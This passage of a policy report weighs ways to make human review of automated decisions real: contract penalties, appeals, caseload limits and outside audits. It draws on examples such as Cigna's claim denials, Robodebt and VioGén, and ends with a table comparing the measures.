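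1. A court either recognises the upkeep of human skill as a legitimate interest and enforces the whole clause, or awards only the actual loss. Contracts always ask for the most that courts might allow.
2. A court recognises that interest only if a pledge would work as a signal in that type of case, given how much the market expects courts to enforce.
3. Cases differ in how easily a client can prove a failure, and proof is never certain.

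Let *m* be the multiple of the actual loss that the market expects courts to enforce, and *F*(*m*) the share of cases in which a pledge of that size works. The courts' decisions then produce an average multiple of

*D*(*m*) = 1 + *λ̄* × *F*(*m*)

where *λ̄* is the most that courts will add to the actual loss, as a multiple of it. Bauer sets *λ̄* at 3 for England. If the market expects a multiple of 2, pledges work in about 46% of cases and the average comes out at 2.38, so expectations rise and eventually reach 4. If they start below 1.77, they fall to 1, at which no pledge works and providers have no reason to keep skilled people. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough, providers may be unable to pay, which can push the market into the lower state. Restoring the cover does not bring it back, at least in the basic version of the model.

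Bauer calibrated these figures rather than estimating them from contract data, and knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. Bauer also discloses running a compliance firm. The result depends mostly on the second assumption. A judge might well think that skilled oversight deserves protection even when the clause is too small to guarantee it, and the downward spiral would then weaken or disappear. The model also concerns contracts between companies, so it does not support fining reviewers.

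Even without these assumptions, a penalty deters a company only if somebody can prove the failure, and a log full of approvals that look proper may make that proof harder to get.

### Appeals to a fresh decision-maker

People affected by a decision can sometimes expose a failure by appealing. In 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, wrote to Cigna about its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. ProPublica reported that she wrote that patients appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation, the insurer's consent before a treatment, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned.

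Out of 100 refusals, then, patients appealed about 20 and won about 16. That 80% success rate can't be applied to all refusals, because patients choose whether to appeal. Those with strong evidence and a helpful doctor are more likely to appeal, which would make the other 80 refusals sounder on average. But others don't appeal because they are too ill, don't know they can, or can afford to pay the bill. The appeal figures alone show only that the overall error rate was between 16%, if none of the 80 was wrong, and 96%, if all of them were.

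A reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, since the patient's doctor may have later sent a missing record. A failed appeal does not prove that the refusal was right, as van Terheyden's first appeal showed. The figures also concern approval before treatment, whereas PXDX handled bills afterwards. Rodgers acknowledged this gap, writing that the figures would suggest a problem with PXDX only "if" they were illustrative of Cigna's commercial plans.

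Checking a random sample of the unappealed refusals would remove much of this uncertainty. Suppose independent doctors examine 200 of them and find 30 wrong, or 15%. About 12 of the 80 unappealed refusals in every 100 would then be wrong, and the overall error rate would be about 28%, or between roughly 25% and 32% allowing for chance in the sample.

Appeals work best when the second reviewer starts from the evidence rather than the first decision. In Medicare Advantage, a different doctor must decide an appeal about medical necessity, and if the plan still refuses, it must send the case to an independent reviewer. But as Green argues, appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal.

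### Fewer cases in more depth

Organisations can also give each reviewer fewer cases. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically from 2016 to 2019, staff sent out debt notices without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to performance targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. A limit on daily approvals encourages proper review, but only if managers drop such targets and the organisation plans for the cases above the limit.

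One plan is to review some cases thoroughly and let software decide the rest. In the department with 120 cases a day, a reviewer could skim all of them or examine 24 properly. Suppose that six of the 120 cases contain an error, that skimming catches 20% of errors, and that proper review catches 80%.

- Skimming every case catches about 1.2 errors a day.
- Examining 24 cases at random catches about one, because those 24 contain only 1.2 errors on average.
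- Examining the 24 riskiest cases catches 2.4, if half of the errors are among them.

In-depth review therefore helps only if the organisation can tell where errors are likely. It should still pick a few of the 24 at random, or it won't learn which errors its risk scores miss. The EDPS warns that people outside the sample get no human check, and errors affecting one group can go unnoticed if the sample contains too few of its members.

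The other 96 decisions are also fully automated in law, so in the EU the organisation would need one of the Article 22 exceptions wherever they have serious effects. Some organisations will prefer to keep a nominal reviewer for that reason. Admitting that nobody reviews a case is more honest, and it lets the claimant know to ask for a human review.

### Outside audit of outcomes

An outcome audit checks whether decisions were right, regardless of how carefully people appear to have made them. Independent experts can decide a random sample of cases again, as they would to estimate the software's error rate. They can also look at what happened later, such as whether a patient refused treatment by the insurer turned out to need it.

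In its letter to Cigna, the House committee asked for figures including the number of claims each medical director had denied and how often patients had appealed and won. An agreement rate is hard to interpret without the system's error rate. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which could be too often or reasonable.

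The auditor has to choose the sample, or the company will supply its best files. The auditor can use the digests from the approval gate to check that nobody has altered a file since the review. How the auditor is paid also matters. AI auditing would need rules like those in Sarbanes-Oxley, which bars accounting firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect the firms' work.

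Audits come too late to help people already harmed by a wrong decision, unless the organisation reopens their cases. Audits also can't detect some errors. If a bank refuses a loan, for example, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The bank could approve a small random share of borderline applications to find out, but it would have to accept some losses.

### The measures compared

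| Measure | What it shows | When it acts | Who can verify it | How people game it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum deliberation window | Time passed between delivery and approval | Before the decision takes effect | An outsider, if an independent party anchors both times | Wait without reading | Delay for everyone in the queue |
| Proof of information access | The reviewer's account opened certain file versions | Before the decision takes effect | An outsider, if the log is complete and anchored | Open files unread, or use a script | Software and staff monitoring |
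| Seeded cases | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | During normal work | An auditor who controls the cases | Learn to recognise the tests | Expert time to write cases |
| Judgment before advice | What the reviewer thinks without the software | Before the decision takes effect | An auditor, if the gate hides the advice | Enter the usual answer | A full review of every case |
| Override rate with an error estimate | The most errors that reviewers can have caught | After a month or more of decisions | An auditor with access to a random sample | Reject borderline cases to meet a target | Expert review of the sample |
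| Officer certification | A senior person vouches for the controls | Each quarter or year | Regulators and courts | Collect junior signatures, avoid bad news | Internal checks and legal advice |
| Justification before use | Evidence that the system and its oversight work | Before launch and after major changes | The approving body and the public | Test under easy conditions, bury problems in the report | Trials and a later launch |
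| Appeal to a fresh decision-maker | Errors in the cases that people contest | After the refusal | The claimant and an independent reviewer | Make appeals slow or confusing | A second review, and effort for the claimant |
| Caseload limit | How much time reviewers have per case | Before review starts | An auditor with staffing and queue records | Split shifts on paper, relabel cases as simple | More staff or fewer decisions |
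| Outside audit of outcomes | How often final decisions are wrong | Months later | The auditor, and anyone who can repeat the sample | Choose the auditor or the files | Independent experts |
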